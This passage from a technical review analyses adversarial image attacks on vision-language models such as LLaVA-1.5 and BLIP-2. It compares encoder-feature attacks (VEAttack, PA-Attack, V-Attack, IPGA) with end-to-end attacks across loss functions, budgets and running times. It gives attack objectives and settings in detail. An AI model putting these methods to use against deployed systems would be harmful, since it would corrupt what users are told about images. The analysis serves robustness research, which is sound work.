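The 3 in the numerator depends on the learned matrix roughly preserving length. If the matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of $\sigma$, the numerator becomes $2\sigma + \sigma^2$. Mei and colleagues measured $\sigma = 1.23$ for the encoder's last layer, which gives 3.97, so the ceiling should be nearer $4/\sqrt{n}$. For LLaVA-1.5 that is 0.17, still far below 1.

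The assumption of uniform attention is a much bigger problem for the proof. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) studied the same type of encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, and found a few tokens that draw attention away from the image features the class token needs. It also reports that replacing these tokens with their neighbours made CLIP better at matching images to captions. *SinkPruner* (2026) likewise finds that class-token attention spikes sharply on a few tokens with unusually large values. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), such tokens in CLIP carry little information about the particular image.

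Uneven attention can raise the ceiling a lot. If the class token reads equally from only four patches, each gets a quarter of the change in step 2, and together their shares have a length of 0.5, compared with 1/24 under uniform attention. If every patch gave just 5 per cent of its attention to the class token, the first of the three routes in step 3 would contribute $0.05 \times 24 = 1.2$ by itself, which would put the ceiling above 1. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) finds that some patches read the class token disproportionately in the middle layers of DINOv2. This is only indirect evidence against the proposition, because DINOv2 is a different encoder from CLIP.

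The weakest part of the proof is that it covers only a single layer. In step 2, almost all of the change comes from the class token's own earlier value. But the class token enters the encoder as the same learned vector for every image, and an attacker can alter only the pixels, so any change to the token must have come from the patches at some earlier layer. The proof doesn't count those changes and assumes that they neither grow nor shrink.

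In an encoder that actually had only one layer, the result would be close to the reverse. With uniform attention, and ignoring the learned matrix, the class token would move by the average of the patches' changes. To move it by one unit, the attacker would have to change the patches by one unit on average, and across 576 patches those changes would have a combined length of at least 24.

The proposition also assumes that both attacks move their chosen features equally far. In practice, the attacks have the same pixel budget, which may move the class token and the patch tokens by very different amounts. Mei and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the movement directly. At each budget they tried, attacking the class token moved the patch tokens much less than attacking the patch tokens themselves did. That measurement and the ablation are good evidence for attacking patch tokens in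 LLaVA, and the proof adds little to them.

### Giving the "away" attack a destination

An away attack has no target features, so the search can succeed by moving only a few patch tokens very far. The model may then get the main object wrong but still answer questions about the rest of the picture correctly. *PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a toward term to VEAttack's objective to try to prevent this.

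They ran 3,000 COCO photographs through the encoder, sorted the results into 20 clusters and averaged each cluster into a "prototype". For each image under attack, they pick the prototype $p$ least similar to it. With $v_j$ for the clean value of patch token $j$ and $v'_j$ for its altered value, the attack maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w_j\,\big[-\cos(v_j, v'_j) + \lambda \cos(v'_j, p_j)\big]$$

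The first term moves the token away from its clean value and the second moves it towards the prototype. PA-Attack sets $\lambda$ to 1. The weights $w_j$ are larger for patches that the class token attends to strongly in the encoder's middle layer. PA-Attack thus depends on attention being uneven, whereas VEAttack's proof assumed it was even. Since the attack shifts the attention, the method recomputes the weights after 50 rounds and then runs another 100.

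On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, PA-Attack lowered the COCO score to 4.1, compared with 7.1 for VEAttack. The gap was larger on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in images, where PA-Attack lowered accuracy to 5.1 per cent and VEAttack to 10.1 per cent. But VEAttack ran for only 100 rounds in this comparison. With 150 rounds each, PA-Attack removed 86.3 per cent of the TextVQA score and the plain attack removed 77.9 per cent. The figures were 56.4 and 48.8 per cent for VQAv2, and 96.5 and 94.8 per cent for COCO captions. PA-Attack is therefore still stronger when both attacks run for the same number of rounds, mostly on question answering, because the plain attack already removes nearly all of the caption score.

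The prototype seems to matter more than the attention weights. After 100 rounds, adding only the prototype raised the damage on VQAv2 from 48.4 to 52.2 per cent, while adding only the weights raised it to 50.9 and brought no improvement on COCO. The choice of target matters little as long as it isn't close to the image. Aiming at the farthest prototype gave an average reduction of 82.9 per cent over three datasets, and aiming at the average of all the guidance photographs gave 81.8. Aiming at the most similar photograph gave only 61.4, because the two terms then pulled in opposite directions.

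### Value vectors, for changing one object

VT-Attack, VEAttack and PA-Attack all try to ruin the model's whole description of an image. An attacker may instead want the model to describe a dog as a cat and get everything else right. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *V-Attack* that patch tokens are a poor target for this, because by the last layer each one contains a lot of information from the rest of the image.

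They attack the value vectors in the encoder's last attention layer instead. The layer computes each token's value vector from that token alone, before averaging across tokens. The vector still contains information that earlier layers mixed in from other tokens, but Nie and colleagues found that it suppresses the few channels that carry most of the global information. In one example picture, the value vector that best matched the word "dog" had a cosine similarity of 0.28 with it, compared with 0.22 for the best patch token. For "horse", the similarities were 0.33 and 0.25.

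V-Attack first applies extra self-attention to the value vectors, to make related ones more consistent. It then compares each vector with CLIP's vector for the source word, "dog", and selects those whose similarity is above the midpoint between the highest and lowest. Finally, it changes the pixels to make the selected vectors less similar to "dog" and more similar to "cat". The objective has both an away term and a toward term, but both refer to words rather than to the clean image's own features. The gradient is therefore not zero at $\delta = 0$, where V-Attack begins.

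Nie and colleagues tested their method, V-Attack, by optimising images on several CLIP encoders at once and giving them to other models, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. GPT-4o scored the results, with one point for a successful substitution and half a point for a partial one. On 300 COCO photographs, V-Attack averaged 0.567 for captions and 0.560 for questions across four victim models, compared with 0.450 and 0.411 for the best earlier method. The paper's headline gain of 36 per cent matches the relative improvement on questions. The improvement on captions was about 26 per cent.

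Some of this gain comes from selecting the right part of the image. Without the selection step, the score for questions on DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463. To isolate the effect of the value vectors, Nie and colleagues built an otherwise identical version that selects and attacks patch tokens instead. It did worse than V-Attack on every model they tested, for both captions and questions. This doesn't contradict VEAttack's ablation, which measured total damage to a model that shares the attacked encoder. V-Attack's scores measure a controlled change, mostly on models with other encoders.

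### The projector's query outputs

BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 have a projector that does much more than LLaVA's. They use a Q-Former, a small transformer with 32 learned queries that each gather information from the encoder's features. The language model receives the 32 resulting vectors, called query outputs. In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) attack these vectors with a method called IPGA. They argue that one summary vector is too coarse for changing a single detail, whereas different query outputs capture different aspects of the image.

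Cao and colleagues use the Q-Former after its first stage of training, before it is connected to a language model, hoping that the attack won't depend on a particular language model. Three losses from that stage push the image towards a target text and away from the original text. The first increases the similarity between the target text and the query output that best matches it. The second raises the probability that the Q-Former's own text decoder writes the target. The third uses a small classifier that predicts whether an image and a text belong together. To change the whole caption, they also add a loss on the encoder's summary vector.

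With perturbations limited to 8/255, the CLIP similarity between BLIP-2's caption and the target text averaged 0.827 for IPGA, 0.767 for Zhao and colleagues' method of matching a target image, and 0.476 for clean images. IPGA's lead was smaller on LLaVA, which has no Q-Former (0.708 against 0.689). For open models, Cao and colleagues optimised the images using the victim's own vision encoder, so these attacks are closer to gray-box, although the paper calls them black-box.

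The difference was larger when the aim was to change the answer to one question. On BLIP-2, IPGA succeeded for 83 per cent of questions, compared with 64 per cent for image matching, and the model also stayed more accurate on unrelated questions, at 81 per cent compared with 72. An optional squared-error term keeps the 29 query outputs least related to the target close to their clean values, which raised accuracy on unrelated questions to 85 per cent without lowering the success rate.

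IPGA is only partly a feature-similarity attack, because its text-generation loss is a cross-entropy loss, computed through the Q-Former's decoder instead of the full language model. When Cao and colleagues tested the three Q-Former losses separately, this one affected the results most. The gain over image matching may therefore come as much from the change of objective as from the choice of query outputs.

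## Does it matter whether feature distance is squared error or cosine?

Papers on encoder attacks often choose squared error or cosine similarity to measure the distance between clean and altered features, with little explanation. The choice makes no difference if every feature vector has the same length. But the vectors for patch tokens vary in length, and in a test on LLaVA-1.5, cosine similarity did far more damage than squared error.

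### When the two measures agree

Squared error adds up the squared differences between the entries of two vectors. Mean squared error, or MSE, also divides by the number of entries, which changes nothing in PGD because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To relate the two measures, expand the square:

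$$\|a-b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 - 2\,a\cdot b$$

If both vectors have length 1, the first two terms are 1 each and the dot product equals the cosine, so

$$\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$$

If an attack scales its features to length 1 inside the loss, a larger squared distance always means a lower cosine, so the attack would take the same PGD steps with either measure.

Without that scaling, squared error has a part that cosine lacks:

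$$\|a-b\|^2 = (\|a\|-\|b\|)^2 + 2\,\|a\|\,\|b\|\,\big(1-\cos(a,b)\big)$$

The first term is the change in length, and the second is the change in direction, multiplied by the two lengths. Suppose the clean feature vector is $z = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and compare two possible changes to it:

| Altered vector | Squared distance | Part from length | Part from direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
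| (6, 8) | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0.6 |

By squared error, an attacker trying to move away from the clean features (3, 4) does better with (6, 8) than with (3, 0). By cosine, (6, 8) makes no progress, because it is twice as long as the clean vector but points in the same direction. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 removes the disagreement. (6, 8) then becomes identical to the clean vector, while (3, 0), whose cosine similarity to the clean vector is 0.6, is at a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8.

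The choice matters most for away attacks, which can increase squared error without limit by making the features longer. In a toward attack, lengthening the features helps only until they are as long as the target's.

### What the gradients reward

Let $z'$ be the altered vector and $\phi$ its angle to the clean vector $z$. The gradient of squared error with respect to $z'$ is $2(z'-z)$, which points straight away from the clean vector. For cosine it is

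$$\nabla_{z'}\cos(z',z) = \frac{1}{\|z'\|}\left(\frac{z}{\|z\|} - \cos\phi\,\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right)$$

This gradient is perpendicular to $z'$, so cosine gives the attacker no reason to lengthen or shorten the vector. At (6, 8) the squared-error gradient is (6, 8), and following it would stretch the vector along the same line, while the cosine gradient is zero. At (3, 0) the cosine gradient is about (0, 0.27). An away attacker moves against this gradient to lower the cosine, which turns the vector further from (3, 4).

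*The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers, 2024) shows that the size of the cosine gradient is $\sin\phi / \|z'\|$, so it shrinks for long vectors. In the paper's simulations, long vectors slowed optimisation about a hundredfold. The paper studies encoder training, where step size depends on gradient size. PGD takes steps of a fixed size, so an attack on one long vector doesn't slow down in this way. In an attack on hundreds of tokens, however, each token's length still affects how much it contributes to the gradient.

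The formula also implies that the two distances weight tokens differently. Under squared error, the gradient on a token's features grows as they move away from their original values, so the tokens that have moved furthest have the most influence on the next step. Under cosine, the gradient peaks at 90 degrees and falls to zero at 180, so a token that has turned most of the way round has little influence on how the attack uses its pixel budget.

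Cosine has its own weakness: it depends on where zero is. Take the features (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so they seem nearly identical. If 10 is the average value of the first feature over all images, subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The squared distance is 4 in both cases. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues found that the features of some encoders are far from centred on zero, and they subtract the average before computing the cosine.

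### One cosine for the image, or one for each token

There are two ways to compare an image's patch tokens by cosine. The attacker can join all the tokens into one very long vector and compute a single cosine, or compute a cosine for each token and average the results. In the single cosine, long tokens count for more:

$$\cos(Z',Z) = \frac{\sum_j \|z'_j\|\,\|z_j\|\cos(z'_j,z_j)}{\|Z'\|\,\|Z\|}$$

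Suppose an image had only two tokens, one of length 10 and one of length 100, and the attack turned one of them by 90 degrees without changing its length:

| Token that turns | Squared error | Single cosine | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 200 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| long | 20,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

With squared error or the single cosine, almost all of the attacker's gain comes from turning the long token. The average of the per-token cosines gives both tokens equal weight. Like the average, the single cosine doesn't change when all of the image's features are stretched by the same factor, but like squared error, it gives longer tokens more weight.

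The published formula for VEAttack, the patch-token attack from the previous section, doesn't specify how to compute the cosine across tokens. In the later PA-Attack paper, Mei and colleagues write the same kind of loss as an average over tokens.

### The comparison on LLaVA

Mei and colleagues ran VEAttack on LLaVA-1.5-7B's patch tokens with three different losses. The third was Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $q$ is from another, $p$:

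$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

To use KL divergence, an attacker first has to convert the features to probabilities, usually with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The divergence is then 0.08 for the change from (3, 4) to (6, 8) and 1.66 for the change to (3, 0). KL therefore ranks these two changes in the same order as cosine distance, but it is above zero for the stretch to (6, 8), where cosine distance is zero.

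These are the scores after each attack, where lower means more damage:

| Loss | COCO captions, 2/255 | COCO captions, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | POPE, 2/255 | POPE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 115.5 | 115.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| Euclidean distance | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| KL divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 | 70.0 | 60.5 |
| cosine | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 42.8 |

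Euclidean distance is the square root of squared error, so for a given image the two have gradients with the same signs and PGD takes the same steps. The cosine attack at 2/255 damaged captions much more than the Euclidean attack at 4/255. Doubling the budget barely helped the Euclidean attack, and the model's POPE score rose slightly, from 62.1 to 64.3. A larger budget lets the features move further, so the extra distance evidently did no further harm to the answers.

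Mei and colleagues write that cosine was the most damaging loss on every dataset and at every budget, but in their own results for VQAv2 at 4/255, KL lowered accuracy to 33.2 per cent and cosine only to 38.4. They tested the attacks on 500 images, so each of these accuracies has a margin of error of around four points, and chance may explain part of the difference. Chance can't explain the gap of more than 30 CIDEr points between Euclidean distance and cosine on captions.

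That gap disappears when the attack targets the class token. At 4/255, the COCO score was 25.2 after a squared-error attack and 25.5 after a cosine attack. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photographs, the scores were 20.6 and 19.8.

In these tests, the advice to attack patch tokens held only with the right loss. Attacking patch tokens with Euclidean distance left a COCO score of 39.6, which is less damage than either class-token attack did. On VQAv2 and POPE, it also did less damage than the class-token attack that used cosine.

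### Why squared error might do so badly

Mei and colleagues' explanation is that squared error may concentrate the change on a few dimensions of the features. If the projector is not very sensitive to those dimensions, little of the change reaches the language model. They argue that cosine changes the whole direction of the features and with it their meaning.

Their own bound for a single-matrix projector, from the previous section, makes this less convincing. By that bound, a change in any direction would keep at least about 60 per cent of its length, so the projector would not come close to erasing a change in any dimension. The argument could still work in a weaker form, because the projector may amplify other directions many times over. Measuring how each loss spreads its change over the dimensions would test this, but the ablation reports only the damage to the answers.

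It's also doubtful that cosine tracks meaning better than squared error does. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that in some simple linear models the cosine between learned vectors can be arbitrary. Rescaling shows how this can happen. If we multiply the first feature by ten everywhere and divide the projector's weights for that feature by ten, the model's answers stay the same, but the cosine between (3, 4) and (3, 0) rises from 0.6 to 0.99. Squared error changes too, so neither measure has a special connection to the model's answers. Cosine is easier to justify for the class token, because CLIP's training compares summary vectors by direction but doesn't directly compare patch tokens with anything.

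A simpler explanation is that an attack can raise squared error by making token vectors longer, which may have little effect on the language model. Vicuna rescales each token to a standard size before each layer's main computations. If the attack mostly lengthens the vectors, much of that change may disappear at the first layer. This would fit the POPE result, in which a larger budget did no more damage.

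Another possibility is that the squared-error attack mostly changes a few very long tokens. Turning a token of length 100 by 60 degrees adds 10,000 to the squared error, while the same turn adds only 100 for a token of length 10. If the long tokens are the uninformative ones with unusually large values described in the previous section, an attack that concentrated on them would reach a high squared error but leave most of the picture readable. This would also explain the tie on the class token, since the error there comes from a single vector and no other token can dominate it.

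But the tie doesn't rule out the explanation based on dimensions. LLaVA's projector never receives the class token, so it wouldn't matter which of that token's dimensions had changed. Averaging the cosine over tokens also doesn't guarantee that the attack spreads evenly across them. In the PA-Attack paper, a few tokens dominated the unguided attack even with the averaged loss.

Two extra runs would separate most of these explanations. One would use squared error after scaling every token to length 1, which is equivalent to averaging the cosine over tokens. If VEAttack used a single cosine over all tokens, this run would show whether weighting tokens by length matters. The other run would use whichever cosine VEAttack did not. If both cosines worked equally well, squared error would do worse because it rewards stretching the features. If the single cosine did as badly as squared error, the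 cause would be the extra weight both give to long tokens.

### Evidence from other attacks

Squared error can also work well. Zini and colleagues used it in their away attacks, which succeeded at least 93 per cent of the time. But their budget was more than three times the larger one in the LLaVA comparison, and a poor choice of loss may matter less with a larger budget.

Wang and colleagues use KL divergence or squared error for VT-Attack's two patch-token losses, and run the attack for 1,000 rounds. When Mei and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, it left a COCO score of 12.2 and a VQAv2 accuracy of 21.4 per cent, much lower than the 38.4 per cent left by VEAttack. VT-Attack combines three losses, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure, but it shows that an attack can do severe damage without using cosine on the patch tokens.

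The number of rounds may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues found that their attack kept improving noticeably until about 800 rounds, whereas VEAttack with cosine cut performance by 84.4 per cent after 10. A comparison at 100 rounds, the standard setting for VEAttack, would then favour cosine. But this can't be the whole explanation, because at 2/255 VT-Attack left a COCO score of 50.8 even after 1,000 rounds, making it slightly weaker than VEAttack with Euclidean distance, which left 46.9.

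Pulfer and colleagues provide independent evidence that cosine works on another model. They used it to attack the SigLIP encoder inside PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model, and the COCO score fell from 131.4 to 16.4. They didn't compare it with squared error, so the result doesn't show which loss is better. The choice may matter less in training. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared cosine with KL as a loss for making encoders robust and found only minor differences.

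### Other meanings of "similar"

Squared error and the averaged cosine both compare each patch with the patch in the same position in the other image. Two photographs of the same dog can therefore have a large feature distance if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other. This is stricter than a toward attack needs, since the attacker usually wants the model to report a dog and doesn't care where it is.

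Optimal transport relaxes this requirement. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) groups each image's patch tokens into ten clusters and finds the matching between the two images' clusters with the smallest total distance. The distance between two clusters is one minus the cosine between their centres. Two images are similar under this loss if they contain similar parts, wherever those parts are. The method also relaxes the matching for clusters that have no good counterpart, so they needn't be paired with unrelated parts of the other image.

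A contrastive loss is low when the adversarial image is closer to the target than to a set of other images. A cosine similarity of 0.6 with the target is therefore a good result if the similarity to the other images is 0.2, but a poor one if it is 0.7.

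## On the same model, which attack does more damage, and at what cost?

On LLaVA-1.5, the strongest end-to-end attack does more damage than any encoder attack tested on the same four datasets. The difference is small for captions and large for questions. A single end-to-end run does less damage than an encoder attack on captions, about the same on one set of questions, and more on another. The encoder attack takes about a third of the time, and its images also work on tasks the attacker didn't plan for.

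### The two gradients

Let $z = f(x+\delta)$ be the features of the altered image, and let $J_f$ be the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each feature responds to each pixel value. By the chain rule, the gradient of a feature loss $D$ is

$$\nabla_\delta D = J_f^{\top} u, \qquad u = \nabla_z D\big(z, f(x)\big)$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss $C$ for a text $y$ is

$$\nabla_\delta C = J_f^{\top} v, \qquad v = J_M^{\top}\,\nabla_m\big[-\log p(y \mid m, t)\big]$$

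where $m = M(z)$ stands for the projected features and $J_M$ for the projector's Jacobian. For a given image, $J_f^{\top}$ is the same in both formulas. The attacks differ only in the vector they send back through it.

With squared error, $u$ is $2(z - f(x))$, whatever the user asks. The vector $v$ depends on the question, the answer and every layer of the language model. It is the direction in which a small change to the features lowers the answer's probability fastest.

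Most of the computation goes into $v$, which requires running the language model in every round. The last step, from features to pixels, takes the same amount of computation in both attacks. Because both attacks go through this step, neither can use a pixel change that doesn't affect the encoder's features.

### An example with two features

Suppose an encoder takes two pixel values and outputs two features, with

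$$J_f = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing the first pixel value by $\delta_1$ moves feature 1 by $3\delta_1$, and changing the second by $\delta_2$ moves feature 2 by $\delta_2$. The budget limits the total length of the change to 0.1, so $\sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2} \le 0.1$.

A feature attack with squared error maximises $9\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2$. It does this by using the whole budget on the first pixel value, which shifts the features by 0.3 along axis 1. Using it on the second would shift them by only 0.1. Changing the first value by +0.1 or −0.1 gives the same distance, so the random noise at the start determines which change the search finds.

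Suppose a user might ask either of two yes/no questions. The answer to question A depends only on feature 2, and the answer to question B only on feature 1. On the clean image, the model gives the correct answer to each question a probability of 62 per cent, or log-odds of 0.5. Raising the relevant feature by 0.1 adds 1 to the log-odds, and lowering it by 0.1 subtracts 1.

An attacker who uses cross-entropy on question A gets a vector $v$ whose entry for feature 1 is zero, so the whole budget goes to the second pixel value. This shifts the features by 0.1 along axis 2, in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely.

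| Attack | Change in features | Correct on A (%) | Correct on B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 62 | 62 |
| cross-entropy on question A | (0, −0.1) | 38 | 62 |
| feature attack, positive sign | (0.3, 0) | 62 | 97 |
| feature attack, negative sign | (−0.3, 0) | 62 | 8 |

The feature attack moves the features three times as far as the cross-entropy attack but has no effect on question A. It has a large effect on question B, but may make the model more confident in the right answer. The cross-entropy attack changes the answer to A and has no effect on B. An attacker targeting B could rerun the cross-entropy attack with B in the loss, and would get the 8 per cent result every time.

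The usual cap on how much each pixel value can change reduces this contrast. If each value could change by up to 0.1, the feature attack would change both, and feature 2 would move as far as it does under the cross-entropy attack. The direction would still depend on the noise.

A real encoder also has far more features. LLaVA-1.5's 576 patch tokens contain 589,824 numbers, and a large shift in them is very unlikely to produce a better description of a cow, so an attack that doesn't use the answer should still ruin most captions. But when a question has only a few possible answers, a model with scrambled features will sometimes give the right one.

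Mei and colleagues report a test on CLIP alone that fits this account. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its summary vector with the vectors of texts that name the classes. An attacker can therefore use cross-entropy on the class names without a language model, and the two objectives need nearly the same access and computing. Averaged over 12 datasets, a smaller version of CLIP classified 58.8 per cent of clean images correctly. At 4/255, VEAttack cut this to 7.3 per cent and cross-entropy to 1.3 per cent. At 8/255, VEAttack still left 4.1 per cent.

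The results on datasets with ten classes are the most informative, because random guessing would score 10 per cent on them. VEAttack, the feature attack, reduced accuracy to 15.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and 13.2 per cent on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The cross-entropy attack reduced it to 2.1 and 0.0 per cent respectively. VEAttack therefore brought accuracy down to roughly chance, while the cross-entropy attack brought it well below chance because its loss specifies which class to avoid.

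### Does a change in the features have to reach the language model?

An encoder attack can affect the answer only if the change in the features survives the projector. Proposition 1 in the VEAttack paper gives a guarantee of this for a projector that is a single matrix $W$. Let $\Delta z$ be the change in the patch tokens, with one row per patch, and $\Delta m$ the change after projection. Then

$$\|\Delta m\|_F \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z\|_F$$

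where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$.

The projector multiplies each patch's row by $W$ separately, so $\Delta m = \Delta z\,W$. This scales the length of each row by at least the smallest singular value of $W$. Squaring these lengths and adding them over all patches proves the result.

For example, a matrix that multiplies one feature by 2 and the other by 0.6 turns a change of (10, 0) into one of length 20 and a change of (0, 10) into one of length 6. No change of length 10 can come out shorter than 6. If $\sigma_{\min}$ were zero, $W$ would erase some changes and the guarantee would be worthless. Mei and colleagues argue that training favors a projector that keeps all 1,024 feature dimensions distinct, which is possible because the projector maps them into a space of 4,096 dimensions.

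The single-matrix assumption doesn't fit LLaVA-1.5, the model in their tests. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), a study that modifies the same model, gives the function between its projector's two layers as GELU, so the projector computes

$$M(z) = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$$

GELU multiplies each number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. Numbers well above zero stay almost the same, and numbers well below zero become almost zero. If a hidden value rises from 4 to 5, the output rises by about 1, but if it rises from −5 to −4, the output changes by only about 0.0001. A change in the features that affected only such negative values would nearly vanish, however large the singular values of the two matrices were.

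The measured value of 0.597 therefore doesn't give a bound for LLaVA-1.5. Its projector has two matrices, and Mei and colleagues give one value without specifying which matrix it belongs to. Their direct measurements, which are better evidence, show that the difference between clean and attacked features grew both before and after the projector as the pixel budget increased. Large changes evidently get through, although the proposition doesn't prove that they must.

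### Why the answer may stay the same

Even for the first LLaVA, Proposition 1 covers only the input to the language model. Suppose the projected features were two numbers and the answer depended only on the second. A change of (6, 0) would satisfy the bound without changing the answer, just as the feature attack in the earlier example had no effect on question A.

In Zhang and colleagues' account, an encoder attack succeeds only if the altered features also change the output after passing through the projector and language model. They compared the 20% of image patches that matter most to CLIP ViT-L/14 with the 20% that matter most to LLaVA while it answers. The overlap, counted as the patches in both sets divided by the patches in either, averaged 0.112. Two random sets would average about 0.11, so the patches that mattered to CLIP did not help predict which ones mattered to LLaVA. Maps of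 which patches matter are only a rough measure of what a model uses, but the result is a reason not to assume that a big change in the encoder means a big change in the answer.

A model can also work with much of the image missing. In the PA-Attack paper, Mei and colleagues masked half of the patch tokens, and the model kept a substantial part of its performance. An attack that badly distorts only a few patches could therefore produce a large feature distance but do little damage.

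The VEAttack paper also plots the language model's hidden states, which are more scattered for attacked images than for clean ones. This confirms that the disturbance reaches the language model, but finding out how many answers change requires scoring them.

### The scores on LLaVA-1.5

Mei and colleagues compared the attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Lower scores mean more damage. VT-Attack, the encoder attack with three losses, ran for 1,000 rounds, while VEAttack ran for 100.

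| Attack | COCO (CIDEr) | Hours | Flickr30k (CIDEr) | Hours | TextVQA (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 115.5 | 1.33 | 77.5 | 0.3 | 37.1 | 0.42 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 13.1 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| end-to-end ensemble | 3.1 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| VT-Attack | 12.2 | 65.0 | 12.3 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 64.8 |
| VEAttack | 7.1 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 6.7 |

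The ensemble did the most damage on all three datasets. It is the series of runs from *Robust CLIP*, by Schlarmann and colleagues, though the paper credits it to earlier work by Schlarmann and Hein.

On captioning, VEAttack did more damage than a single run of APGD, even though it had no access to the language model or the correct caption. This may be because an attack that makes one caption improbable can still leave the model able to produce another that scores well on CIDEr.

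The captions support this explanation. In Mei and colleagues' examples, the captions produced under APGD were wrong but kept parts of the original, such as "in the water", "running" and "spraying water". Those produced under VEAttack had nothing to do with the photographs and mentioned a table and a bear, food, or a game controller. The examples cover only three images, but the captions fit the scores.

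On TextVQA, the model's accuracy was 8.1 per cent under APGD and 10.1 per cent under VEAttack. With 500 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about two and a half points, so the test doesn't show which attack is stronger there.

The ensemble's lead is not in doubt. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested it on the same model at 2/255, and it did more damage at that budget than VEAttack did at 4/255:

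| Dataset | Ensemble, 2/255 | VEAttack, 2/255 | VEAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 4.0 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 1.6 | 10.7 | 6.3 |
| TextVQA (%) | 0.5 | 13.8 | 10.1 |
| VQAv2 (%) | 2.9 | 42.9 | 38.4 |

The gap is widest on VQAv2, in large part because the ensemble includes targeted runs that try to make the model answer "Maybe" or "Word". Hardly any question in the dataset accepts either answer, so the model scores zero when such a run succeeds. An away-type encoder attack cannot steer the model toward a chosen answer.

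Better encoder attacks narrow the gap in captioning. Under PA-Attack, the model's COCO score fell to 4.1, only a point above its score under the ensemble, and its TextVQA accuracy fell to 5.1 per cent, lower than under the single APGD run. On VQAv2, however, accuracy was still 32.5 per cent under PA-Attack, compared with zero under the ensemble.

### How much time the encoder attack saves

With the same number of rounds and the same budget, VEAttack took a third as long as APGD on COCO and Flickr30k, and slightly less than a third as long on TextVQA. It was about five times as fast as the ensemble on COCO, six times on TextVQA and eight times on Flickr30k. VEAttack needed about 52 minutes for 500 COCO test images on one Nvidia A6000 graphics card, or roughly 6 seconds per image. The ratios imply about 19 seconds per image for APGD and 30 for the ensemble.

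Mei and colleagues claim that VEAttack is eight times faster than the ensemble. For COCO, that figure comes from a version that ran for 50 rounds instead of 100, with a budget of 8/255 instead of 4/255. This version took 5.3 hours and left a score of 5.5. Halving the rounds is a legitimate way to save time, but doubling the permitted change to the image gives VEAttack an advantage that the ensemble didn't have, so the fivefold figure is fairer.

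The hours for the end-to-end attacks are also estimates, which Mei and colleagues scaled up to the full dataset from runs on a subset of the images. The estimate should be reasonably accurate for APGD, which does the same work on every image. It is less certain for the ensemble, which stops early on images it has already broken, so its time depends on how many difficult images the subset contained.

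Running time depends on much more than the choice of objective. On OpenFlamingo, Schlarmann and colleagues' ensemble took 40 minutes on average, compared with 5 hours and 8 minutes for Schlarmann and Hein's earlier attack, and did more damage. This nearly eightfold saving came largely from the faster half-precision runs at the start. Both attacks used the model's output, so careful engineering of an end-to-end attack saved more time than VEAttack saves over APGD.

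An encoder attack can also be slow. VT-Attack took 65 hours on COCO, more than one and a half times as long as the ensemble, and did less damage. It took this long because it runs 1,000 rounds, whereas VEAttack needs few rounds and each one is quick.

### One image, several tasks

The comparison so far favours an end-to-end attacker who knows what the user will ask. Mei and colleagues also made images with APGD for one task and tested them on the others, again on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. OK-VQA questions require some outside knowledge as well as the picture.

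| Attack | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD made for COCO captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD made for VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| APGD made for OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

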